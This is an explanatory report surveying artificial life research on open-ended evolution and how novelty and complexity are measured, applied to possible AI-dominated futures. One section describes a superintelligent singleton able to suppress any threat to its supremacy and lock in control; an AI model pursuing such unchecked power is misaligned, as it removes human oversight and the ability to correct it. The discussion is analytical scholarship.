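# Would an AI-dominated future keep producing novelty? Evidence from artificial life research on open-endedness

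## What is open-ended novelty, and what would an AI-dominated future be?

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new kinds of things without settling into a final state. The usual example is biological evolution, which still produces new species and new ways of living after roughly four billion years. Many researchers would add technology, science and art, as *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* does. For more than thirty years, researchers in a field called artificial life have tried to build computer worlds with the same capacity, but most of those worlds stall after a while. Their results bear on whether new kinds of things would keep appearing in the long term in an AI-dominated future, where AI systems do most of the inventing, deciding and building.

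### Artificial life, and a program that copies itself

Artificial life studies "life as it could be", in any material that can support it, while biology studies the life that happens to exist on Earth. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025) lists altered genes, inorganic chemistry, robots and computer programs among those materials. The field took shape after a workshop that Chris Langton organised in September 1987, and its journal, *Artificial Life*, began in the winter of 1993–94 (Dorin and Stepney, 2024, *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?*). The software branch matters most for this report's question because a researcher can run a computer world many times, change one rule and watch what happens.

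Most of these worlds rely on Darwinian evolution. Offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), but imperfectly (variation), and some variants leave more offspring than others because of their differences (selection).

To illustrate, suppose a block of computer memory has room for a thousand programs. Each program is ten instructions long and only copies itself into memory, one instruction per step. When the memory is full, each new copy overwrites a random program. Copying occasionally goes wrong, and most errors produce a program that cannot copy at all. But suppose one error drops an instruction that did nothing. The mutant now finishes a copy every nine steps instead of ten. Given unlimited room, 90 steps would turn one original into 512 programs (nine doublings) and one mutant into 1,024 (ten doublings), so the ratio of mutants to originals doubles every 90 steps. If the mutant starts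 as one program in a thousand, its descendants will fill about half the memory after about 900 steps, unless an early accident wipes it out.

Fitness is this success in leaving copies, relative to rivals. In the example, the faster copier spread because it copied faster, without anyone scoring the programs. This is natural selection inside a computer. A designer can instead supply a fitness function, a score used to choose which variants the computer copies. Selection is then artificial, as in breeding. Tierra, the best-known early world of self-copying programs, had no fitness function.

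The toy world also shows how evolution can continue after novelty ends. Programs get shorter until every remaining instruction is essential. After that, errors still happen and the population still changes, but nothing different in kind spreads. The world has reached a plateau, the point after which a system keeps changing but its measured novelty or complexity no longer grows. This happens partly because of the substrate, the basic rules and materials of an evolving world. Here the substrate is an instruction set and some memory, and programs can do nothing except copy themselves.

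### Novelty, diversity, complexity and value

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) observe in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* that the "end" in "open-ended" can mean a stopping point or a goal. A process stuck in a repeating cycle has reached its final state, even though it may run forever. A roll of the dice has no goal, but it stops within a second. They want to capture processes that, like biological evolution, have neither a stopping point nor a goal. When variation, inheritance and selection drive such a process, it is called open-ended evolution.

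That still leaves open what the process has to keep producing. Novelty by itself is easy to get. A computer that prints random thousand-bit strings will in practice never repeat itself, since there are about 10<sup>301</sup> such strings, but nobody would call the output inventive. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar example, a very simple system built by Hintze that endlessly generates new entities, all of them statistically much alike.

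Counting only adaptive novelty, meaning new features that persist because they help their bearers, excludes the random strings but still admits trivial cases. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, records a counterexample from Alastair Channon in which strings of bits evolve in an environment that favours longer strings. Every added bit is a new adaptation and the strings can grow without limit, but nothing interesting ever happens.

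Diversity, the number of different kinds that exist at one time, can fall while novelty rises. The computer was one new kind of product, but it replaced two others, the typewriter and the mechanical calculator. A seed bank is the reverse case, because it holds enormous diversity but produces nothing new. Complexity can also fall while novelty rises. When bacteria come to live permanently inside a larger organism, the partnership is a new kind of living thing, but the bacteria often lose much of their complexity. The computer and bacteria examples come from Banzhaf and colleagues, who conclude that continual novelty is necessary for open-endedness but not sufficient, and that continually growing complexity is sufficient but not necessary.

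Value is the hardest of the four to define. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, show that a learner can keep gaining new information that has no value. Their example is a gambler with ten slot machines, who can learn new facts forever by measuring each machine's average payout to more and more decimal places. But choosing the best machine never takes more than log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, and anything the gambler learns beyond that doesn't help with the choice. Zhu and Van Roy therefore call an environment open-ended only if a learner can keep acquiring information that it needs to gain more reward. They are criticizing a 2024 definition by Hughes and colleagues, under which a system is open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable.

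Researchers disagree about whether open-endedness should include value. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard definition of creativity requires both novelty and value, whereas many definitions of open-endedness require only novelty. Including value also raises the question of whose value counts. An adaptation is good for its bearer, so a more infectious virus is an adaptive novelty even though most people would rather do without it. A future could be highly inventive in the biologist's sense and still contain little that anyone now alive would care about.

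### Why researchers have no agreed definition

Participants in the York workshop therefore gave up on a single definition. They concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution, that one system may show more than one of them, and that researchers should say which kind they mean. A 2018 workshop in Tokyo produced a second list. The two lists correspond roughly as follows.

| York list | Tokyo list |
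|---|---|
| New adaptations; new kinds of entities; growing complexity of entities; growing complexity of interactions | Interesting new kinds of entities and interactions |
| Major transitions | Major transitions |
| Evolution of evolvability | Evolution of evolvability |
| (no counterpart) | Semantic evolution |

Every entry includes the word "ongoing" because a single new adaptation does not make a process open-ended. A major transition is an evolutionary change in which formerly independent reproducers become parts of a new, larger reproducer, as when single cells gave rise to animals. Evolution of evolvability is change in the capacity to evolve, for instance through a new way of mixing genes. Semantic evolution is change in what things mean within a system. The evidence for it comes from human culture, such as the tags people add to photographs on a website or the changing meanings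 of keywords in patents.

Taylor and colleagues insist on separating such hallmarks, which an observer can look for, from the mechanisms that might produce them. Workshop participants had suggested that large populations, long runs and large spaces of possible organisms might all be necessary. Those are guesses about causes, which experiments should test, so they don't belong in the definition. Channon made the same complaint about including growing complexity in the definition, because then nobody could ask whether open-endedness causes complexity to grow.

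The Tokyo list is simpler than the York list, but its leading entry contains the word "interesting", which Packard and colleagues admit is vague and subjective. They did not agree on the best way to divide up the subject and expected later work to replace their categories. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still reports a split between researchers who look for variety and those who look for complexity, and Zhu and Van Roy write in June 2026 that no coherent definition exists.

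Definitions of open-endedness differ partly because of ordinary academic untidiness, but also because a researcher who wants to count new kinds of things has to decide beforehand what sort of thing to count, such as genes, species, programs or tags. An open-ended process is one that may produce something outside that list. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of societies of language-model agents, traces the disagreements over definitions to this difficulty.

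### New within the model, new to the model, new concepts

The most useful response so far is to state explicitly that novelty depends on a prior description. Banzhaf and colleagues start from the idea that anyone who calls something new is comparing it with a model, meaning a description of what the system contains and how it behaves. The concepts available for building such models form a meta-model. They compare the meta-model to the key of a map, which lists the kinds of symbol the map may contain, while the map itself shows where the roads and rivers are. On this account, novelty comes in three grades.

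*Variation* is novelty within the model. Something the model already describes takes a new value, as when a finch's beak grows longer or the price of an existing product goes up.

*Innovation* changes the model but needs no new concepts. When an ecosystem gains a species or an economy gains a product, the model needs another entry of a familiar type.

*Emergence* changes the meta-model, because a new level of organisation appears that the old concepts cannot describe. For example, single cells begin to live as one organism, or traders in a world that had only individuals pool their resources and form a company.

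Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence. Variation does not count, since every dynamic system has it. A moving car, for example, constantly changes state but never gains a new kind of part.

Tim Taylor adopted the scheme in *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems* but renamed its grades exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty, partly because "innovation" and "emergence" already have too many other meanings. He also disagrees with Banzhaf and colleagues on two points. First, he counts ongoing exploratory novelty as open-ended if it is adaptive, because a fixed space of possibilities may be so large that evolution could not visit all its good regions within the lifetime of the universe. Second, he measures novelty against the model that applied when the system started, so he counts each appearance of a multicellular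 organism as transformational. Banzhaf and colleagues count only the first as emergence and later ones as innovation, because the meta-model by then includes the concept.

Taylor's point about size is fair, and it makes the boundary between variation and the other categories less sharp. The distinction is still useful, because a civilisation could produce a billion new songs a day without ever producing a new kind of music, and counting the songs would not reveal this. Grades under this scheme still depend on the observer, since two people with different models may grade the same event differently. But they have to state their models to use it, so they can find out where they disagree.

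### Three futures

In this report, an AI-dominated future is one in which AI systems make most of the world's decisions about what to build, study and copy. This definition covers very different arrangements, and findings from artificial life research may apply to them differently.

One possibility is a singleton, a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term, writes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that such a power can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, but the relevant case here is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that no rival can thwart. The definition does not require such a world to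 be uniform. Bostrom says that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, and that a superintelligent one might even run evolutionary algorithms to increase diversity if this served its ends.

In a population of competing AIs, unlike a singleton, many systems pursue separate goals and none can control the rest. Those that do well gain resources and make more copies or successors. This is the future that most resembles an artificial life experiment, because it would have inheritance, variation and selection. But Bostrom warns that evolutionary pressures need not push in desirable directions. Under his broad definition, competitors that all came to hold the same values would together count as a singleton, even if none had conquered the others.

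In a mixed society, AI systems do much of the work, but people still supply some of the goals and ideas, and some of the judgement about which results are worth keeping. This is the closest of the three futures to the present, so evidence from current AI use bears on it most directly. "Singleton" and "competing AIs" describe who holds power, while "mixed society" describes where new ideas come from, so a mixed society could in principle exist under a benevolent singleton or among rival powers. In the pure forms of the other two futures, human contributions no longer make much difference.

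Any of these arrangements might become permanent. Lock-in is a state in which the goals or institutions that govern the future can no longer change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century might shape the very long run, says "can" must be read loosely, because some of the central cases involve rulers who could change course but never will. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the future becomes locked in at a given moment if there was real uncertainty about it beforehand and far fewer possibilities have any serious chance afterwards. A singleton is the obvious candidate for lock-in, but Forethought also describes a lasting balance of power in which defence is so much easier than attack that no side can ever dislodge another.

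Lock-in would not necessarily end novelty, since a permanent constitution might protect experimentation forever. Novelty might also end without lock-in, because even a world with no permanent institutions might run out of ideas. We therefore have to consider separately whether a singleton, a world of competing AIs, and a society where humans still take part would continue to produce innovation and emergence, or reach a plateau where only variation remains.

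## How are ongoing novelty and growing complexity measured?

Watching an evolving world doesn't reliably show whether it has reached a plateau, because mutants come and go in every generation whether or not they matter. Researchers have therefore tried to count only the novelties that matter. The oldest method, evolutionary activity statistics, dates to work by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard in 1992. It assumes that a useful feature will stay in use longer than it would by chance.

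### Counting what persists

The researcher first chooses which components to count, such as genes, whole genomes, organisms or species. Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* sets out the current form of the calculation. A component gains one point for every time step in which it exists. Its score drops to zero if it dies out, but it regains its old points if it reappears. Total cumulative activity is the sum of the scores of all components present, and diversity is the number of components present.

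Suppose a world at step 10 contains three components, A, B and C, which have existed for 10, 4 and 1 steps. Its total cumulative activity is 15 and its diversity is 3. Some of that persistence may be luck, so the researcher also runs a neutral shadow, a copy of the system in which selection is random. Whenever an organism is born or dies in the original world, a randomly chosen organism reproduces or dies in the shadow. The shadow has the same births, deaths and mutation rates, but nothing in it survives because it is useful. If no component in the shadow lasts beyond 5 steps, only A has persisted longer than chance explains, so only A counts as adaptive. B might be useful too, but 4 steps are too few to show it.

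Channon subtracts the shadow one component at a time. A component gains a point for each step it exists in the real world and loses one for each step it exists in the shadow. Suppose A existed in the shadow for 3 steps, B for 5 and C for 3. Their adjusted scores are then 7, −1 and −2. Channon uses the absolute value of the lowest score, here 2, as the threshold for adaptive significance, and again only A passes. Channon also resets the shadow to match the real population after each recording, because otherwise the two would drift so far apart that comparing them would mean little.

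When a component first crosses the threshold, new activity equals its score at that moment divided by the diversity. If A crossed with a score of 3 while two components were in use, new activity at that step was 1.5. A adds nothing afterwards, however long it survives, so new activity stays positive only if more components keep crossing the threshold.

Researchers can classify a system by which of these quantities keep growing over a long run. In 1998 Bedau and colleagues distinguished systems whose adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. Others later split these classes, and Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues merged the results into one scheme in *The MODES Toolbox*.

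| Class | Median activity per component | New activity | Diversity | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zero | zero | bounded | none |
| 2 | unbounded | zero | bounded | uncreative |
| 3 | bounded | positive | bounded | bounded |
| 4a | bounded | positive | unbounded | unbounded |
| 4b | unbounded | positive | bounded | unbounded |
| 4c | unbounded | positive | unbounded | unbounded |

Class 2 covers worlds such as a settled ecosystem, where the old species persist and nothing new succeeds. The class exists because persistence is an imperfect sign of progress. A component that selection holds constant, or "living fossil", gains a point at every step, so a single one can raise the average score forever. Channon therefore uses the median, but Dolson and colleagues point out that the median also rises forever if more than half of the components are living fossils. A system in class 4b may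 therefore be less inventive than its label suggests.

### Channon's five-step test

Channon used these statistics in a test for the first entry on the Tokyo list, the ongoing generation of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. The test has five steps, and a system must pass each one to move on to the next.

1. Compute total cumulative activity without a shadow. If it levels off, stop.
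2. Build a shadow and recompute everything with the adjusted scores.
3. Check that the adjusted total and median both grow without limit and that new activity stays positive.
4. Check that complexity, which Channon measures as the number of different components in one individual, keeps growing as the world gets bigger.
5. Find out how fast it grows.

Step 1 takes little effort and rules out nearly every system. When Channon wrote, the only self-contained systems known to have passed it were life on Earth, a computational ecosystem by Pichler, and Channon's own Geb, a world of agents whose neural networks evolve. Geb was the only artificial one to have passed step 3. Step 3 is stricter than the table above because it requires a growing median, which a class 4a system lacks.

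Step 4 accounts for the fact that growth can't be strictly unbounded, since every computer has finite memory and the Earth has a finite number of atoms. Channon borrows David Ackley's idea of indefinite scalability. A system may hit a ceiling, but increasing the population or memory must keep raising that ceiling, with no known end. Geb does this, though very slowly. Each time the experimenter doubles both the length of the world and the limit on neurons, the most complex individual gains fewer than two active genes. At that rate, a population of 6.4 quadrillion agents would still have fewer than 60 active genes each, while the roundworm *C. elegans* has about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Channon regards faster growth as the grand challenge for this kind of open-endedness.

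In 2005, Stout and Spector tried to fool the test with dull systems, using populations that drifted at random, evolved towards a fixed fitness function, or had a fitness function that changed at regular intervals. None reached the unbounded class, which Stout and Spector attributed largely to subtracting the shadow component by component. The result is reassuring about the systems they tried, but it can't rule out a cleverer counterexample. Dolson and colleagues consider it relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without resembling anyone's idea of open-endedness.

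Passing one part of step 3 is also easier than passing all of it. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* that new activity stays positive in several configurations of Genelife, a version of the Game of Life in which each live cell carries a genome. They see potential for further work on Genelife but do not claim that it matches Geb's result.

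### Measuring degrees of open-endedness

The MODES toolbox measures how strongly a system shows each hallmark of open-ended evolution, so a researcher can adjust one setting and see whether the measurements change. Dolson and colleagues, who developed it, think efforts to classify systems as open-ended or not have mostly been unproductive.

The shadow is hard to build for many systems, so MODES usually replaces it with a persistence filter. The researcher labels every organism at one moment, waits a fixed number of generations, and keeps only those that still have living descendants. Without selection, it typically takes about 2N generations for all members of a well-mixed asexual population of N organisms to descend from one original member, so a much shorter wait lets lucky lineages through. Selection speeds this up, which makes shorter waits workable. Channon objects that lineages can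 persist by luck, an effect the shadow removes. Dolson and colleagues reply in effect that random drift is a real part of evolution and that keeping some of it is mostly an advantage.

The researcher then disables the sites in a genome one at a time. If fitness falls, the site was useful. Reducing genomes to their useful sites prevents functionally identical organisms from counting as different kinds.

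To see how the four measures work, suppose kinds A and B passed the filter last time. Now A, C and D pass, making up a half, a quarter and a quarter of the filtered population, and their genomes have 12, 9 and 15 useful sites. C had also passed once before, long ago.

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Kinds that did not pass last time | 2 (C and D) |
| Novelty | Kinds that have never passed before | 1 (D) |
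| Complexity | Useful sites in the most complex kind | 15 |
| Ecology (diversity) | Shannon entropy, −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is each kind's share | 1.5 bits |

A world that alternates forever between two states it has already been in would score above zero for change but zero for novelty. The entropy measure rises when there are more kinds and when the population is spread more evenly among them, so a population with a thousand kinds scores low if nearly all its members belong to one kind.

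Novelty, complexity and adaptation need not rise together. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) followed one population of digital cells that could form groups, through 101 sessions of three hours each. The researchers tracked novelty by describing distinct body forms, of which they found ten. They measured complexity by counting the genome sites that affected fitness, and adaptation by running contests between each session's typical organism and the population from the session before. The three were only loosely related and sometimes diverged. The researchers chose this population from 40 because its groups had a striking asymmetrical shape, so the study can't show how often such divergence occurs.

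### A test in 2026: the Tree of Life Simulation

Lana Sinapayen's Tree of Life Simulation is a 50-by-50 grid in which agents move, eat one another, clone themselves and die. Random agents keep appearing in the middle of the grid. Most die without reproducing, but after a few hundred steps a lineage usually becomes established, and plots of the descendants' traits then show separate branches that look like species. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps each and applied the first three steps of Channon's test.

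They counted genes, defining a gene as one value of one inherited property, such as a speed of 3 or a maximum of 6 offspring per step. The other properties were maximum energy, the energy spent on each offspring, maximum lifespan and age at maturity. Most of the properties have no upper limit, so the number of possible genes is in principle infinite.

Total cumulative activity seemed to keep growing in 8 of the 20 runs, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in the other 8. De Pinho and Sinapayen call this a partial pass of step 1. No run passed step 3, because in every run new activity was zero most of the time, and the total and median, adjusted for chance, were bounded and even fell below zero. The eight apparent successes therefore disappeared after the adjustment. "Partly passes" is a generous description, since the system passed only step 1, which doesn't control for chance.

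The failure is less conclusive than it looks, because the components counted were genes. A new species that combined an old speed with an old lifespan and an old energy limit would not add to the gene count. But a speed of 51 in a world that had previously reached 50 would count as a new gene, even though it is only variation in the terms of Banzhaf and colleagues. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest repeating the test with individuals or species as components. They also judged by eye whether each curve was levelling off, and acknowledge that a more systematic method would be better. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several mathematical curves to the data and checking whether the best one has a limit, a technique that biologists have used on bacteria in the laboratory.

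### Why noise looks complex

Counting useful sites requires a genome and a measure of fitness. For pictures, texts or behaviour, researchers often use compression instead. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this exactly for every string, but a file compressor gives a rough upper estimate. A thousand bits of repeated "01" compress to a short instruction, while English text compresses less because its patterns are subtler.

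A record of a thousand coin tosses barely shrinks when compressed, so measuring complexity by compressed size gives pure noise the highest score, above a description of any organism or symphony of the same length. A rise in compressed size in an evolving world may therefore reflect either growing organisation or accumulating junk.

One way to avoid mistaking noise for complexity is to compare a pattern with blurred versions of itself. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) builds on a measure called multiscale structural complexity, which adds up how much a pattern differs between neighbouring levels of resolution. A plain grey field scores near zero because it looks the same at every level. White noise also scores near zero, while nested structures such as biological tissue score high. The paper's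 new version applies the idea to time. It records how differently the parts of a system are behaving at each moment, and scores how much that record changes when averaged over longer and longer windows. In tests on three kinds of artificial world, settings chosen for a high score also scored higher than random settings when the researchers ran them again. The measure solves the noise problem reasonably well, but a high score shows organised activity at many time scales and doesn't show that anything has appeared for the first time.

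### Hintze's trivial model

Arend Hintze built a system that does well on simple measures of growth but is still dull. Taylor describes it in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and moves by following its genome, which is made up of the symbols *left*, *right* and *forward*. An agent earns points for every square it crosses, but it earns fewer when more agents cross the same square, so it gains by going where others do not.

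Hintze measured complexity as the size of a genome after compression with zlib, a common tool, and diversity as the number of edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another. Both grew exponentially, although the model only ever evolves longer and more unusual walks. Hintze claimed that the model met every requirement for open-ended evolution in several earlier lists, including one by Taylor, who disputes this.

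Hintze concluded that the field needs better definitions of complexity and diversity, and should stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor agrees about the definitions but not about giving up that pursuit, because reaching a high level of complexity is a different goal from continuing to innovate. Tierra, for example, produced complex and varied programs early on and then no further significant innovations. Taylor thinks Hintze's walkers are dull because each symbol has one fixed meaning and the world has no physics, so no arrangement of symbols can do anything except walk. In Taylor's terms, the model can produce exploratory novelty but not expansive or transformational novelty.

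That diagnosis is convincing, but it depends on judging which differences are differences in kind, and the model's own statistics don't provide a way to do that. This is why the Tokyo list still uses the word "interesting". Channon replaces it with adaptive significance, counting any entity as an interesting new kind if it has a component that persists more than chance would explain. Channon accepts that this leaves out anything interesting that gives its bearer no advantage, which would exclude much art. The definition also includes uninteresting adaptations, such as the endlessly lengthening bit strings that Channon himself offered as a counterexample at York.

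### Novelty to an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, and defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and so on, which may be organisms, aircraft designs or game strategies. After seeing the first *t* of them, the observer tries to predict a later one, X<sub>T</sub>. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes its average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

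A system produces novelty if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. In other words, if the observer stops learning at time t, some later artefact will always be harder to predict than the one at T.

*Learnability* means that seeing more of the history makes any given future artefact easier to predict. Formally, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] for every T and all t < t′ < T.

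Suppose a student reads a laboratory's papers in order, and their expected error on a future paper equals how many papers ahead it is. After 10 papers, the error is 10 for paper 20 and 20 for paper 30, so novelty holds because the error is larger for later papers. Learnability also holds because reading 5 more papers reduces the error for paper 20 to 5.

Requiring both novelty and learnability excludes noise, which compression could not do. A television showing random static is learnable at first, because the viewer gradually learns the odds of each dot being black or white. Once the viewer knows those odds, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static is not novel. If someone keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary kind of static, the viewer may always be surprised, but the earlier kinds don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable. Hughes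 and colleagues also define the two conditions in terms of compression, where novelty means that future artefacts need longer descriptions and learnability means that more history makes those descriptions shorter. Unlike zlib, the observer can use everything seen so far.

Here too, the observer must decide what is "interesting", by choosing ℓ, the error it cares about. A student who studies a paper's method and ignores its font has made such a choice. Hughes and colleagues accept this, and require only that the observer fix ℓ in advance, without knowing the system, and that ℓ apply to the artefacts as they are. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artefacts and find its own inventions interesting instead.

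The definition also sets no minimum rate at which novelty must grow. If the expected errors for successive artefacts were 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the system could qualify as open-ended because each error would exceed the last, even though the errors had almost stopped growing. For practical use, Hughes and colleagues therefore add a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned an expanding range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended with a horizon of one month.

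### Information that pays

Zhu and Van Roy do require a pace, and replace the observer with an agent that seeks reward. Suppose θ stands for the unknown facts about an environment and A for the agent's action. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an action must carry to earn at least ρ on average:

B<sub>ρ</sub> = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

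Here the mutual information I(θ; A) measures how closely the choice of action reflects the unknown facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of the rewards it earns, averaged over time, grow at least in proportion to time.

Few familiar problems qualify, and the gambler's ten slot machines are not among them. Even infinitely many machines would not qualify if their payouts were independent, because the average bit-equivalent can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of plays. It could reach at most about 10 bits after a thousand plays and about 20 after a million.

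Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that passes. It works like an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward while it is on. The amounts come from a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches help. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of them and sees a noisy total. Turning on an unknown switch lowers the reward on average, but there is always another good one to find, so getting more reward always takes more knowledge. The rewards need not be unlimited, since a variant that gives a reward of either 0 or 1 also passes.

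This definition excludes the gambler's useless decimal places, but it applies more narrowly than Hughes and colleagues' definition. It describes environments rather than histories, Zhu and Van Roy have worked it out only for slot-machine problems like this one, and it needs a reward, which has no agreed form in biological evolution. The endless row of switches also resembles Hintze's walkers, because every discovery in it is another switch. An environment can therefore meet a demanding mathematical definition of open-endedness without ever containing a new kind of thing.

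### When the observer cannot keep up

Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, a system can stop being open-ended without changing, if its observer falls behind. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. At some point in AlphaZero's training, an average player can no longer learn how to improve by studying its strange moves. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never have found it novel. An observer's memory also limits what it can learn. Someone who reads ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the definition of a derivative, which makes the article on the chain rule harder to follow despite all the reading.

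In an AI-dominated future, people might be the observers who can't keep up. They would then be unable to tell AI systems that produced science beyond human understanding from AI systems that produced elaborate nonsense, because in neither case would studying the past output help them predict the next item. Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority for safety reasons, and say that a system worth building must be able to help people keep up with it. That is a reasonable aim for designers, but a measure that relies on human observers is a poor guide to what machines are producing among themselves.

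A more capable observer could help. Hughes and colleagues suggest language models as judges, and *TerraLingua* already uses one, an "AI Anthropologist", to score novelty in societies of AI agents. Its developers compared its analyses with human assessments, but people can check it this way only where they can still follow what the agents do. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all sufficiently good observers might eventually agree, if their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours the simplest. They leave this question open, and no real observer can carry out the method exactly.

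Activity statistics have the advantage that a researcher can count how long a component lasts without knowing what it does. But in Geb, the score keeps rising while the agents' behaviour rapidly becomes impractical to observe directly beyond the early stages of a run. Channon therefore wants a system that passes step 3 and produces inventions people can see, partly because looking at them might expose a flaw in the test.

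### Kinds that nobody listed

Counting only the kinds of things listed in advance can miss a new kind completely. In an example from Banzhaf and colleagues, traders in a market form the first company. Records of individual traders show only that a few of them have stopped trading, so the most important novelty in the market's history is recorded as a small fall in diversity.

The usual way round this, according to Packard and colleagues, is to define an enormous space of possible entities and start evolution in a small corner of it. The counts then work until evolution has exhausted the space. Another option is to let an algorithm learn the categories as data arrives, as Bedau and colleagues did with patents. This finds clusters that nobody predicted, provided they show up in the kind of data collected. De Pinho and Sinapayen mention a third proposal, which is to describe a world at the level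 of its physics and chemistry, so that genes and individuals are patterns to discover rather than categories set in advance. A person or program would still have to recognise those patterns.

Some researchers doubt that any fixed measure can succeed. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) argues, following Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined beforehand. Hughes and colleagues disagree and consider measurement both possible and important. Stepney and Hickinbotham are themselves less pessimistic in practice. Channon and colleagues describe how the pair studied Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols evolve in an arms race with parasites. The pair began with a general measure of activity that any system could use, then devised new measures for the particular defences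 that had evolved. This approach can track new kinds of novelty as they appear, but a measure designed for one system's defences cannot show whether that system produces more novelty than another.

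## Why do artificial evolving worlds stop producing anything new?

Most artificial worlds eventually stop producing novelty, however researchers measure it. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still reports that complexity usually plateaus. Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria describe a general consensus, in *What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, that these systems lack some element of the steady innovation seen in nature, but researchers disagree about which one. Much of the evidence comes from two worlds of self-copying programs, Tierra and Avida.

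### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra with a program that could already copy itself, skipping the origin of life. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared in a geologically short time. Instruction sets like Tierra's can carry out any computation, so Ray expected that evolution could reach any level of complexity.

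In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes a memory that holds about 60,000 instructions, each one of 32 kinds. The first program, called the ancestor, is 80 instructions long. It finds its beginning and end by searching for short marker patterns, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as an independent program. The programs take turns on the processor. Once memory is 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, and it tends to remove old and error-prone ones first. Variation comes from random bit flips, which occur roughly once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and also at a slower background rate.

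No program can overwrite another's memory, but any program can read and run another's code, which makes parasites possible. A single flipped bit can turn the marker for the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measures its own length as 45 instructions and produces offspring that lack the copying routine. They can't reproduce alone, but when one calls the missing routine, the system searches nearby memory for a matching marker and, if it finds one in a full-length neighbour, runs that neighbour's routine. Parasites have less to copy, so they outbreed their hosts until hosts become scarce and most parasites can't find a routine to run. The hosts then recover, and the cycle repeats.

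An arms race followed, in which 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites and a 51-instruction parasite got round the resistance. Hyper-parasites then evolved with an altered copying routine that took over the processor of any parasite that ran it and made the parasite copy the hyper-parasite. They drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. This population produced 61-instruction programs that could copy themselves only when a similar program was next to them in memory, and later 27-instruction cheats that exploited this cooperation. All this took about a billion executed instructions. In a separate run of 15 billion, Ray found a program that copied three instructions instead of one on each pass through its loop, a time-saving trick that human programmers also use.

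Evolution then stopped producing anything new. Where selection favoured short programs, the programs in each run shrank until they could get no shorter, at 22 instructions in the best case and 27 or 30 in others. In runs that favoured neither long nor short programs, lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another million or two. Quiet and chaotic periods alternated after that, but Ray never saw the population move to a different range. Taylor's *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2014) reports that every run eventually reached a stasis in which the only new variants were neutral, making no difference to survival or reproduction.

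### Standish's measurements: longer programs, but no more complex

Russell Standish tested whether the growth in length was also growth in complexity. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measures the complexity of a program by counting how many other programs of the same length behave identically:

C = ℓ − log<sub>32</sub> ω

Here ℓ is the program's length and ω is the number of equivalent programs. If 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything without changing what it does, the program has 32<sup>20</sup> equivalents and a complexity of 80 − 20 = 60 instructions. Junk adds equally to both terms, so this measure avoids scoring noise as complex.

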